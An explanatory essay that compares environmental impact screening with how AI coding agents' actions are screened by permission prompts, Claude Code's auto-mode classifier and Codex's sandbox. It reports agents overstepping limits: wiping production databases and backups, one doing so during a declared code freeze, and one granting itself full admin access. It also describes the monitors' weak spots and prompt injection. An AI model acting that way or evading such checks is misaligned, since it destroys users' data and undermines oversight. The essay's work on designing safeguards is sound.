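# Deciding which AI agent actions need deeper review: lessons from impact assessment

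## What is screening, and why do AI agents need it?

Screening means deciding, before anyone acts, how much review a proposal needs. Environmental agencies screen construction projects, university ethics boards screen studies that involve people, and software companies now screen the commands that AI programs propose to run. In all three fields, reviewers have limited time and most proposals would do little harm, so someone has to choose which ones to review closely.

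Under the US highway rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, resurfacing an existing road normally needs no further environmental approval, provided it meets conditions such as taking little new land. Building a new motorway normally requires an environmental impact statement, a full study of how the project will affect its surroundings. Few people would approve a motorway without such a study, but nobody wants to pay for one just to resurface a road. At the US Department of Energy, the median contractor's bill for an impact statement was $1.4 million between 2003 and 2012, according to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress.

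An AI model with access to a company's computers might use one command to open a file and, a few steps later, another to delete the production database, which holds the live data the company's customers depend on. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, said that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent erased the firm's production database and its backups with one call to its cloud provider, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

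Impact assessment, the practice of studying a project's effects before anyone builds it, is a useful comparison because officials have spent decades deciding which projects need deeper review. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026) traces the highway procedures back to guidelines from November 1970. Lawsuits, audits and other records from those decades show how the sorting went wrong.

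### Agents, actions and permission prompts

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model only produces text. Its developers give it descriptions of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser and a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer). When the model writes a request in the right format, known as a tool call, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes its next call, and this repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it.

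An action is one step of that loop, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test. The agent might search the project for the test, read two files, run the test to see the error, edit a line and run the test again. That one request leads to six actions, and three of them, the search and the two file reads, only retrieve information.

The harness can pause before executing a proposed action and ask a person for approval, which is called a permission prompt. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that uses the usual form of prompt. Before the agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a job, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The agent can read logs and manuals without approval.

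If every action needed a prompt, a person would face a few dozen in a typical session and hundreds or more in the long sessions, where people hand over the most work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 working sessions by 43 developers who used two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median session contained 25 tool calls and the mean was 101. One session in ten had at least 176, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers' sessions averaged about 110 tool calls, with 2 million calls across almost 18,000 sessions. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 28.5 million tool calls by agents running on GitHub's servers, averaged 45.6.

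### Reviewing everything, reviewing nothing

A person who took ten seconds to read each prompt would need four hours to review 1,438 actions. The median tool call in the trace by Zhu and colleagues took 0.3 seconds, so the agent would be waiting for the reader nearly all of that time.

People do not keep reviewing permission prompts carefully. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% alone does not establish inattention, since a careful reader would also accept most prompts if most actions were harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The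 prompts also do little to help people judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, found that the most common prompt is a raw command on a single line.

Many users give up and switch the prompts off. The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data that new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them a user had turned on automatic approval. That figure doesn't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong. But the harm can be severe. Among cases where it was known whether the victim recovered the data, 40% were beyond full recovery.

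Telling an agent to be careful is no substitute for checking its actions. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). Another agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series (Landymore, 2026).

Road builders face the same dilemma. In figures that GAO published in 2014, the White House office that oversaw US environmental reviews estimated that about 95% of them were exemptions and fewer than 1% were full impact statements. Requiring a full statement every time would have meant producing more than a hundred times as many, while never requiring one would have left even the motorway without a full review.

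### Three tiers and two errors

Both fields use three tiers of review: none, light and full. In the US, the resurfacing job gets no case-by-case study because it belongs to an exempt category, a class of projects that are normally harmless. The motorway gets the full statement. A project whose effects are not yet known gets a shorter assessment, partly to find out whether it needs the full statement.

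With no review, the harness runs the agent's command. A light review might use an action classifier, a model separate from the agent that allows or blocks each proposed action. In a full review, a person who understands the system works out what the command will affect before letting it run. A permission prompt can be a light or a full review, depending on how carefully the person checks the command. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes choosing among the tiers by asking whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

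Screening can make two kinds of error. A missed case, or false negative, is a harmful proposal that screening lets through without the review it needed. A needless review, or false positive, is a harmless proposal that screening holds up. Reviewing nothing would miss every harmful proposal, while reviewing everything would delay every harmless one and catch all the harmful ones only if reviewers stayed attentive. Between these extremes, for a given quality of judgement, a screen that catches more harmful proposals also holds up more harmless ones.

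Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm, and the screen correctly classifies 90% of the harmful actions and 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held for review | 9 | 99 (needless reviews) | 108 |
| Let through | 1 (missed case) | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The screen catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones. The reviewer therefore sees 108 alarms, and only one in twelve is real. Most of the alarms are false because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

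As harm gets rarer the proportion gets worse. Let one action in 1,000 be harmful instead of one in 100, and run the same screen over 10,000 actions. It now catches 9 harmful actions and holds up 999 harmless ones, so the reviewer wades through 111 false alarms for each real one. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it holds up, then

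share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. In the last example, perfect detection would raise that share only from 9 in 1,008 to 10 in 1,009. For half of the alarms to be real, the screen would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless actions. False alarms can also cause missed cases, because a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred of them may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

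Anthropic has measured this trade-off on its own two-stage action classifier. A fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. The filter alone held up 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier held up only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

In a hypothetical stream of 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, those rates mean the filter alone would hold up about 8,500 harmless actions and miss 7 harmful ones. About one in 92 of the actions it flagged would be harmful. The full classifier would hold up 400 harmless actions and miss 17 harmful ones, and about one in six of its flags would be correct. It would therefore miss ten more harmful actions but cause about 8,000 fewer needless interruptions. Whether that is better depends on what those ten actions are. In Anthropic's design,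 a needless block usually means the agent has to retry once. A missed action might take a few minutes to reverse from a backup, or it might be as serious as the PocketOS incident.

The 17% figure is also unreliable. It comes from 52 dangerous actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

### Who or what assigns the tier

The easiest way to screen is to decide in advance, using a list or a threshold, what needs deeper review. The US highway rules list landscaping, fencing and bicycle lanes among the exempt projects. They also exempt projects that receive less than $6 million in federal funds, a limit that officials adjust for inflation. Congress set that limit in a 2021 law, and the U.S. Department of Transportation replaced the old $5 million limit in the rules in September 2026. *PegasusAI Studio* bases its rule on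 location, so an agent may freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory.

Lists are quick and predictable, and anyone can look up whether an action needs review. But they respond only to the features they name, and a name or a sum of money is only a rough proxy for harm. For example, Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks *rm*, the standard command for deleting files, doesn't stop a line of Python from deleting the same files. This gap is wide because shell commands make up more than 45% of all tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' data, and a shell command can run almost anything.

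Case-by-case screening means examining each proposal individually. Under the highway rules, a listed project is normally exempt, but if it involves "unusual circumstances", such as substantial controversy on environmental grounds, the agency must study whether the exemption is proper. An action classifier screens agents' actions in this way. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of the code, and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier should block that, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A list of forbidden commands couldn't handle this case correctly, because the same command is fine when the user has asked for it. But case-by-case screening requires a new judgement for every proposal, and some of those judgements will be mistaken.

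Under self-classification, the party that wants to act chooses its own tier. US highway law also allows this. The current rule, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *FHWA categorical exclusions*, lets federal officials agree to have a state's transport department decide on their behalf that its projects qualify for exemption. These agreements last at most five years, and the officials must monitor them. A state's engineers know their roads better than federal officials do, but they also want their projects built. Maine's department signed an agreement on exempt projects in February 2026, according to FHWA's *Programmatic Agreement* (2026).

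An agent that labelled its own commands as safe or risky would be in much the same position. It has the fullest record of what it has just read and why it chose the command, but its label would decide whether it could continue. Anthropic's engineers kept the agent out of that decision by using a classifier that sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

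## How do environmental laws decide which projects skip review?

In the United States, the federal agency that wants to build, fund or permit a project also decides how closely to study it. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires agencies to consider a project's likely effects before committing to it, but allows them to go ahead even if they predict serious harm. In the European Union, national authorities make this decision under a shared directive. Both systems sort projects mainly by type and size, then rely on officials' judgement to catch the ones sorted wrongly.

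### One cable, three tiers

Suppose a company wants to bury half a mile of power cable across federal land. The Act covers the project because the land is federal, and a federal grant or loan would often have the same effect. Many projects have no such federal link. About 95% of US solar capacity stands on private land, where projects generally need no decision under the Act, according to *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis for the non-profit Clean Air Task Force (Zapatka and Landau, 2026). Congress can also exempt projects from the Act, as it has for some microchip factories.

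The agency that manages the land first checks its list of categorical exclusions, the exempt categories of US law. Suppose the list includes cables shorter than a mile in ground that earlier construction has disturbed. The company's cable fits, so the agency can clear it in days or weeks without writing an environmental assessment or an impact statement.

Before it applies an exclusion to a project, the agency should look for extraordinary circumstances, meaning signs that the project could do significant harm even though its category normally does not. A colony of protected birds nesting along the route might be one. The current guidance is Scarlett's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. It lets an agency keep the exclusion despite such circumstances if the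 agency concludes that significant harm is unlikely, or if the company changes the project to avoid it. The agency should then briefly record its reasons. Its own procedures may be stricter.

If the exclusion no longer fits and the agency doesn't know how serious the effects would be, it writes an environmental assessment, a light review that Congress has capped at 75 pages. Officials might study how many birds nest at the site and how far the noise of digging carries. If they conclude that the effects will not be significant, they issue a finding of no significant impact, and the environmental review ends.

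If agencies can foresee a significant effect, they must prepare a full environmental impact statement. Its main text can be up to 150 pages long, or 300 for an unusually complex project. An agency that expects significant harm from the outset can skip the environmental assessment and start with the statement.

A project can also move down a tier if the company promises safeguards. For example, the assessment for a cable might show that digging in spring would drive birds away, and the company might agree to dig only in autumn. The agency can then issue a mitigated finding, which is a finding of no significant impact that depends on the promised safeguard. The cable needs only a light review, although the original plan would have needed a full one.

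This gives the company a reason to protect the birds early, while changing the plan is still cheap. But the finding holds only if the company keeps its promise. If the contractor runs late and digs in April, the project does the damage that would have required a full statement, and nobody has written one.

### How an agency creates an exclusion

The rules behind these steps have changed a good deal since 2023, when Congress amended the Act to mention categorical exclusions for the first time. Agencies had used them since the late 1970s. The amendments defined exclusions, allowed agencies to adopt one another's, and set the page limits and deadlines for the longer reviews. In April 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations, first issued in 1978, which had required each agency's procedures to be consistent with them. Agencies now work from the amended Act and their own procedures, such as the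 highway rules. In April 2026 Scarlett's guidance replaced the Council's 2010 guidance on exclusions, but the new guidance doesn't have the force of law.

Under the Act, an exclusion is a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". Scarlett reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not", without giving a percentage. If 1,000 projects a year used an exclusion and 5% of them would do significant harm, the category would still seem to meet the definition, but 50 harmful projects a year would skip review unless the check for extraordinary circumstances caught them. Regulators had approved the Macondo oil well under an exclusion before it blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

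To create an exclusion, an agency compiles a written record of its evidence that the category is normally harmless. The record should contain more evidence for categories that might do more harm. The agency consults the Council, typically for 30 days, and then publishes a notice of where people can find the record. The Act does not require it to ask for public comment. The agency should state the exclusion's limits in plain language, such as a maximum length or a restriction to certain areas.

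Much of that evidence can come from the agency's own files. If officials have assessed 40 short cables and found no significant impact every time, they can argue that the next one needs no assessment. If two of the 40 assessments did find a significant impact, Scarlett suggests looking for what those two projects had in common and writing a limit that keeps such projects out. An agency may also rely on expert opinion, published research or a similar exclusion at another agency. It can use past impact statements if it explains why studies of potentially harmful projects support an exemption. It can also use findings of no significant impact that depended on a safeguard, but the safeguard has to become part of the exclusion. If the earlier cables were harmless because crews dug only in autumn, the exclusion should cover only autumn digging.

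The problem with this evidence is that a finding of no significant impact is a prediction made before the project begins. Scarlett invites agencies to compare these predictions with the actual impacts if they have the data, but adds that they aren't required to collect it. An agency could therefore base an exclusion on 40 predictions that nobody has checked.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the Council's withdrawn regulations called for evidence that a category had no significant effect "individually or in the aggregate", and for a round of public comment. The 2026 guidance leaves out the aggregate test. This matters for small projects because a thousand short cables could together damage a habitat that no single cable would harm.

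Adopting another agency's exclusion is quicker than creating a new one. The adopting agency identifies the exclusion, consults the agency that created it about whether the new use is appropriate, tells the public, and documents the adoption. It doesn't need its own record of evidence or the Council's approval. The Council's search tool lists more than 2,000 exclusions from over 80 agencies. The consultation is the main protection against a bad match, such as an agency applying a cable exclusion to marshes when it was written for dry scrubland.

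If an agency repeals or narrows an exclusion that another agency has adopted, the adopter may keep using the old text as long as the reasoning behind it remains valid. Scarlett's examples of reasons to remove an exclusion are that nobody uses it any more, that the agency's legal powers have changed, or that the Act no longer covers the activity, and they don't include evidence that the category turned out to be harmful.

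Congress can write exclusions too, and it doesn't have to show that the category is normally harmless. The Congressional Research Service warns that such exclusions may leave out site-specific conditions and may stay in force even if the projects turn out to do significant damage, because only a new law can change them.

An agency can also combine exclusions if its procedures allow it. One exclusion might cover the purchase of a strip of land and another the cable that crosses it, but the agency must still make a single decision about the whole project. Courts have often had to rule on what counts as one project.

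### Europe's annexes

The European directive on environmental impact assessment dates from 1985, and the current version from 2011, with amendments in 2014. It requires that a project be assessed before it gets consent if it is likely to have significant environmental effects, for example because of its nature, size or location. Three appended lists, called annexes, turn that rule into a screening system.

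Annex I lists projects that always need a full assessment, such as oil refineries and motorways. Annex II lists types of project that may need one, including wind farms, shopping centres and car parks. For these, each country can set thresholds, use case-by-case screening, or combine the two. Whichever they choose, countries must take into account the criteria in Annex III, which cover the project's characteristics, its location and the kind of impact it could have.

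Germany's rules for wind farms with turbines taller than 50 metres show how the pieces fit together.

| Number of turbines | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | No screening and no assessment |
| 3 to 5 | Officials screen for effects on sensitive places |
| 6 to 19 | Officials screen for any significant effect |
| 20 or more | Full assessment |

For a wind farm of three to five turbines, officials first check whether the site has any special ecological sensitivity. If it doesn't, they don't require a full assessment. If it does, they require one only if the turbines could harm what makes the site sensitive.

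The directive has a rough equivalent of the American mitigated finding. When applying for screening, a developer can propose measures to prevent significant harm. If the authority decides that no assessment is necessary, it must state those measures in its decision.

### Ireland's options

Ireland is reconsidering how to combine thresholds with judgement. It now sets only upper limits that trigger a full assessment automatically. The Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *Current EIA Screening Thresholds* include draining more than two hectares of wetland, and the limit for housing is 500 homes. Below the limits, planning officials must look at every project of a listed type, however small, starting with a brief preliminary examination. If that leaves a realistic doubt, the developer must supply more information for a formal screening decision.

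The *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025), which the law firm Fieldfisher Ireland wrote for the Irish planning regulator, identified seven possible systems and judged four workable.

| System | Small projects | Medium projects | Large projects | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case screening only | Screened | Screened | Screened | Netherlands, for most types |
| Lower limit plus screening | Exempt | Screened | Screened | England |
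| Upper limit plus screening | Screened | Screened | Assessed | Ireland |
| Both limits plus screening | Exempt | Screened | Assessed | Germany, France, Austria |

The other three systems would use a lower limit, an upper limit or both, without case-by-case screening, so officials could not use judgement on projects near a limit. To catch every harmful project, a country would have to either set the limits so low that many harmless projects needed a full assessment, or write detailed rules for each type of project that accounted for wildlife, heritage, climate and much else. Fieldfisher Ireland expected such rules to be slow to write and easy to challenge in court.

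Each workable system has drawbacks. Case-by-case screening produces a reasoned decision for every project, but it takes the most staff time, and developers cannot tell in advance whether they will need an assessment. An upper limit removes that doubt for large projects but leaves officials to examine all the small ones. A lower limit spares them that work, but the government has to justify where it sets the limit. Thousands of harmless projects will still need screening if the limit is too low, and a court may strike it down if it is too high. Fieldfisher Ireland saw merit in using both limits but did not recommend any one system.

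In *Public Consultation Environmental Impact Assessments Screening Thresholds* (2026), open from 29 May to 30 June 2026, Ireland's Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage asked the public whether to add lower limits to create what it called a "traffic light system". Small projects would get a green light, large ones would get a red light until assessed, and officials would screen those in between. If the lower limit were 50 homes, for example, a scheme of 20 would need no screening, an official would screen one of 200, and one of 600 would still need a full assessment.

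The main purpose is to spare small builders and householders. *Environment Impact Assessment Traffic Lights Study* (McCormack, 2022), an earlier study for the same department, points out that supplying the information for formal screening is no great burden for a large company but could be for somebody with a small domestic project. Removing screening may not reduce delays much, though. *Public Consultation on Environmental Impact Assessments (EIA) Screening Thresholds* (Kilroy, 2026), a response from the builders' professional body CIOB Ireland, supports a traffic-light system but blames planning delays largely on understaffed local authorities.

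### Changes under negotiation in Brussels

The EU may soon change its rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (December 2025) would set maximum durations for assessments, give developers a single point of contact, and create simplified procedures for "strategic projects" such as data centres, semiconductor plants and renewable energy.

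According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, a summary of the proposal, officials would screen changes to existing projects, such as converting an industrial site or extending its working life. They could require a full assessment only if the change involved major works with risks at least similar to those of the original project. The EEB, a network of environmental groups, objected in its *Letter to ambassadors on the Regulation on speeding up environmental assessments* (2026) that large industrial plants could avoid assessment indefinitely. The objection has some force, because a plant extended in modest steps might never undergo works as risky as its original construction.

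None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). Their version would include an exhaustive list of strategic projects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). Parliament adopted its own position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. The directive as amended in 2014 applies until the member states and Parliament agree on a text.

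### How many projects skip review

Zapatka and Landau found that 91% of energy-related reviews in the United States were categorical exclusions. They used a public collection of documents from about 60,000 federal reviews, of which 31,508 concerned energy. The Department of Energy (19,370 reviews) and the Bureau of Land Management (11,375), which manages much of the federal government's land, account for 98% of the energy reviews, so the 91% figure reflects those two agencies much better than the government as a whole. Exclusions made up 96% of reviews at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management.

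The figure is also a share of decisions rather than of construction. Many of the exclusions covered paperwork or research grants, while a single impact statement might cover an enormous solar farm. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity were more likely to get a deeper review, as one would hope. But the data can't show whether any particular project got the right tier of review, because the documents record only what the agency decided.

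The only government-wide figure is the Council's estimate of about 95%, which is based on what agencies report to it. GAO found in 2014 that agencies did not routinely count their exclusions or environmental assessments, so nobody could check the estimate. Counting has improved since, but Zapatka and Landau still found little data from important agencies such as the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers.

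European figures cover only projects that officials looked at individually, so they measure something different even though they look similar. Among the 19 national responses that allow a comparison, 95% of the Annex II projects that authorities screened between 2017 and 2022 needed no assessment. The figure leaves out projects too small to be screened and those large enough to need an assessment automatically.

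Where a country sets its lower limits therefore affects the share of screened projects that need an assessment. Fieldfisher Ireland quotes national counts from a European Commission review. In Germany, which exempts many small projects, officials screened 4,195 Annex II projects in 2018 and required an assessment for 85 (2%). The Netherlands has hardly any lower limits, and even the smallest theme park must be screened. Officials there screened 906 projects that year and required an assessment for three (0.3%). In 2021, assessments were required for 15 of 896 screened projects in the Netherlands (1.7%) and 146 of 4,147 in Germany (3.5%). According to the Commission's review, the national data are incomplete.

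In 2018, the Netherlands carried out about 300 screenings for each assessment, which suggests that much of the screening was needless. The ratio could also be high because developers improve their plans when they know an official will look at them, or because officials let harmful projects through. Telling which explanation is right would require checking what damage the projects did after they were released.

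### What a size limit gains and loses

A size limit is quick to apply. A German wind farm of two turbines is exempt without any study, whereas individual screening decisions took 86 days on average in a set of European examples. Developers can also plan ahead. In Ireland, anyone proposing more than 5 megawatts of wind power knows from the start to budget for a full assessment. A limit also produces the same result wherever it applies, while two authorities using their own judgement can reach opposite decisions about nearly identical projects, both with good reasons.

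The size threshold for a full assessment is partly arbitrary. Ireland automatically requires one for a car park with more than 400 spaces, the Belgian region of Wallonia for more than 750, and Austria for at least 1,500. The rules differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but nothing about car parks explains a nearly fourfold difference. Harm usually rises gradually with size, and these governments have set their thresholds at different points.

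A more serious weakness of size limits is that they take no account of location. Austria used to require an assessment for an urban development only if it covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. A project in Vienna fell below that limit although it was close to a UNESCO World Heritage Site. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not exempt such projects on size alone. A rule based on how many files a shell command deletes would fail in the same way, because deleting one file in a production database can do more harm than deleting a thousand in a temporary folder.

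Governments can correct for this by tightening the limits near known sensitive places. England applies no lower limits to projects that lie even partly in a national park or other protected area. Portugal has instead recently relaxed its limits outside such areas. Some Portuguese practitioners report that renewable energy developers have responded by volunteering for assessments they no longer need.

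Maps of sensitive areas don't cover every place where protected species live. Bats may roost in an old farm building miles from any nature reserve, and a small housing scheme that replaces the building could harm them. For such cases, England and France keep what Fieldfisher Ireland calls a safety net, a power to call in any project for closer review even if it is below the limit. Germany has no such power. Even in England and France, someone has to notice the bats first, and nobody is responsible for looking for them when a project is below the limit.

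## How do agent systems decide which actions run without review?

Agent systems also exempt some kinds of action from review and examine the rest individually. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. In the older manual mode, only reads run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, an action classifier replaces most of the prompts, and many actions skip the classifier too.

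Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing login test and push the result to the team's shared code repository. The agent reads the test, edits a source file, runs the tests and pushes the code. Anthropic sorts such actions into three tiers. Reading the test is in Tier 1 and editing the file is in Tier 2, and neither gets any review. Running the tests and pushing the code are in Tier 3, where the classifier reviews them lightly.

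### What skips the classifier

Tier 1 starts with a fixed allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can add their own rules. For example, a user who doesn't want to keep approving the same test command can allow *npm test*, and Claude Code will then run it without using the classifier.

It's easy to make a rule that lets commands run without review too broad. Allowing every command that begins with *python* exempts almost anything, since a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and many had allowed a whole programming language, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode suspends these broad rules but keeps narrow ones like *npm test*. Even a narrow rule can allow a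 harmful option that its author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a delay each time.

Tier 2 lets the agent edit files inside the project folder. Checking every edit would slow ordinary coding, and the user can inspect the changes later through version control, which records successive versions of the code. Reviewing edits afterward is a weaker safeguard, and it covers only the files that version control tracks.

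Some files in the project folder are too sensitive to edit without review. The *.git* folder holds the repository's history, and the *.claude* folder holds the agent's own settings, so an agent that could edit it freely could loosen its own restrictions. Anthropic lists these and a few dozen others as protected paths. In auto mode, edits to them generally go to the classifier even when a user's rule would allow them. England similarly withholds its size exemption from projects in national parks.

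### How the classifier decides

Tier 3 covers all other actions, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier, a language model, first applies a fast filter that gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. An action that passes runs immediately. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

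The second stage can release an action that the filter flagged, but it can't catch one that the filter let through. The filter therefore has to flag actions more readily than the second stage does. For the same reason, the second stage reduces needless blocks but increases missed cases.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the web pages and files that the agent has read. Leaving out that material protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a page or file to hijack an agent. But it also hides useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

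Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands into one line, the classifier should treat the whole line as one action. This approach is meant to fix the weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in filters that look only for *rm*.

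The classifier then compares the action with a list of block rules. Anthropic began with more than twenty and has since added many others. They cover four broad kinds of harm:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an unknown repository
- bypassing other people's checks or interfering with their work, for example by changing a live system without approval

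Some routine work is allowed even though it might otherwise match a rule. The agent may install software packages that the project already lists and push to most branches of the repository it is working in. In the login example, the classifier would probably allow both the test run and the push, as long as the code contained no passwords or other secrets.

Now suppose a colleague has uploaded new code in the meantime, so the repository rejects the push. The agent could try a force push, which replaces the shared version with the agent's and may erase the colleague's work. A block rule covers force pushes, so the action can go ahead only if the user has authorised it.

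### What counts as permission

To lift the block on a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force push, that detail is the branch, so "force-push this branch" authorises it, while "clean up the repo" and "you can force-push" are too general. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force push needs a new one.

The same test catches an agent that does more than the user wanted. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The user had authorised a change to access rights, but not this one, and auto mode stopped it.

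Users can also impose restrictions in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. However, the classifier rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the restriction as a rule, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code condenses old messages in a long session. A user who needs a firm guarantee has to write a rule in the settings.

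Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that was given the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the other versions tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Deleting a branch may be harmful, or it may be exactly what the user wanted. Environmental screening doesn't have this problem, because digging in spring harms nesting birds whether or not the developer asked for it.

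### Later additions

Some actions can also harm people other than the user, or do damage that the user wouldn't notice in time. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve, even at the user's explicit request. The built-in hard deny covers sending private code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

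Organisations can add their own hard denies, but an administrator who writes a new list and leaves out the placeholder for Anthropic's defaults will accidentally remove the built-in rule.

Other additions give the classifier facts that a command's text doesn't contain. The same push can be routine if the repository is private or a serious leak if it is public, so the classifier now considers the destination. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to it when the session began. If the agent connects another repository during the session, the classifier treats it as external.

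An organisation can describe other trusted places in ordinary prose, as it might for a new engineer. Claude Code ignores such descriptions in the project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could include exemptions written by its author.

Claude Code now also checks for unsaved work before a command such as *git reset --hard*, which returns files to their last recorded version. The command does no damage if nothing has changed since then, but it can destroy a day's work if the user hasn't recorded it. Claude Code passes the result of the check to the classifier. Without these checks, the classifier would have the same weakness as Austria's size limit, which applied regardless of what stood near a building site.

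### What happens after a block

The session usually continues after a block. The agent is told that the classifier blocked the action, and usually which rule applied. Its instructions are to look for a safer method without trying to evade the block. After a blocked force push, it could download the colleague's changes, combine them with its own and push normally.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The user can also open a list of recent blocks and allow a retry of a particular action.

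This fallback works only if somebody is there. When auto mode was new, Claude Code ended any unattended run that reached the limit. Now, if a run has no way to ask a person, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a few mistaken blocks from ending an overnight run. But Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and the new behaviour gives such an agent more attempts when nobody is watching.

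If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code normally refuses the action. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete something like the user's entire home folder, it bypasses the classifier and asks the user. In the terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code refuses the command.

### Who gets auto mode by default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers had to choose it themselves until 28 September, when Anthropic extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan (Anthropic, 2026). In October, the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the individual and Team plans.

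Users can pick another mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Unattended runs also start in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action in them that would need a prompt unless someone has arranged its approval in advance. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

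### Codex draws the line with a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex needs no review for actions that its sandbox allows. The sandbox limits what commands can reach, and the computer's operating system enforces those limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let the agent read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but not use the internet.

Codex's sandbox restricts which files a command can change, so it doesn't have to detect dangerous commands. If a Python script tries to delete a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it, just as it would block *rm*. Inside the project, the *.git* folder and Codex's own settings are read-only, but the agent can still damage the other files from within the sandbox.

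When the agent needs to cross the boundary, for example to download a package, it asks for approval. The request goes to the user unless somebody has turned on Auto-review, which sends it to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent for review. The main agent is trying to finish the task, so it may treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

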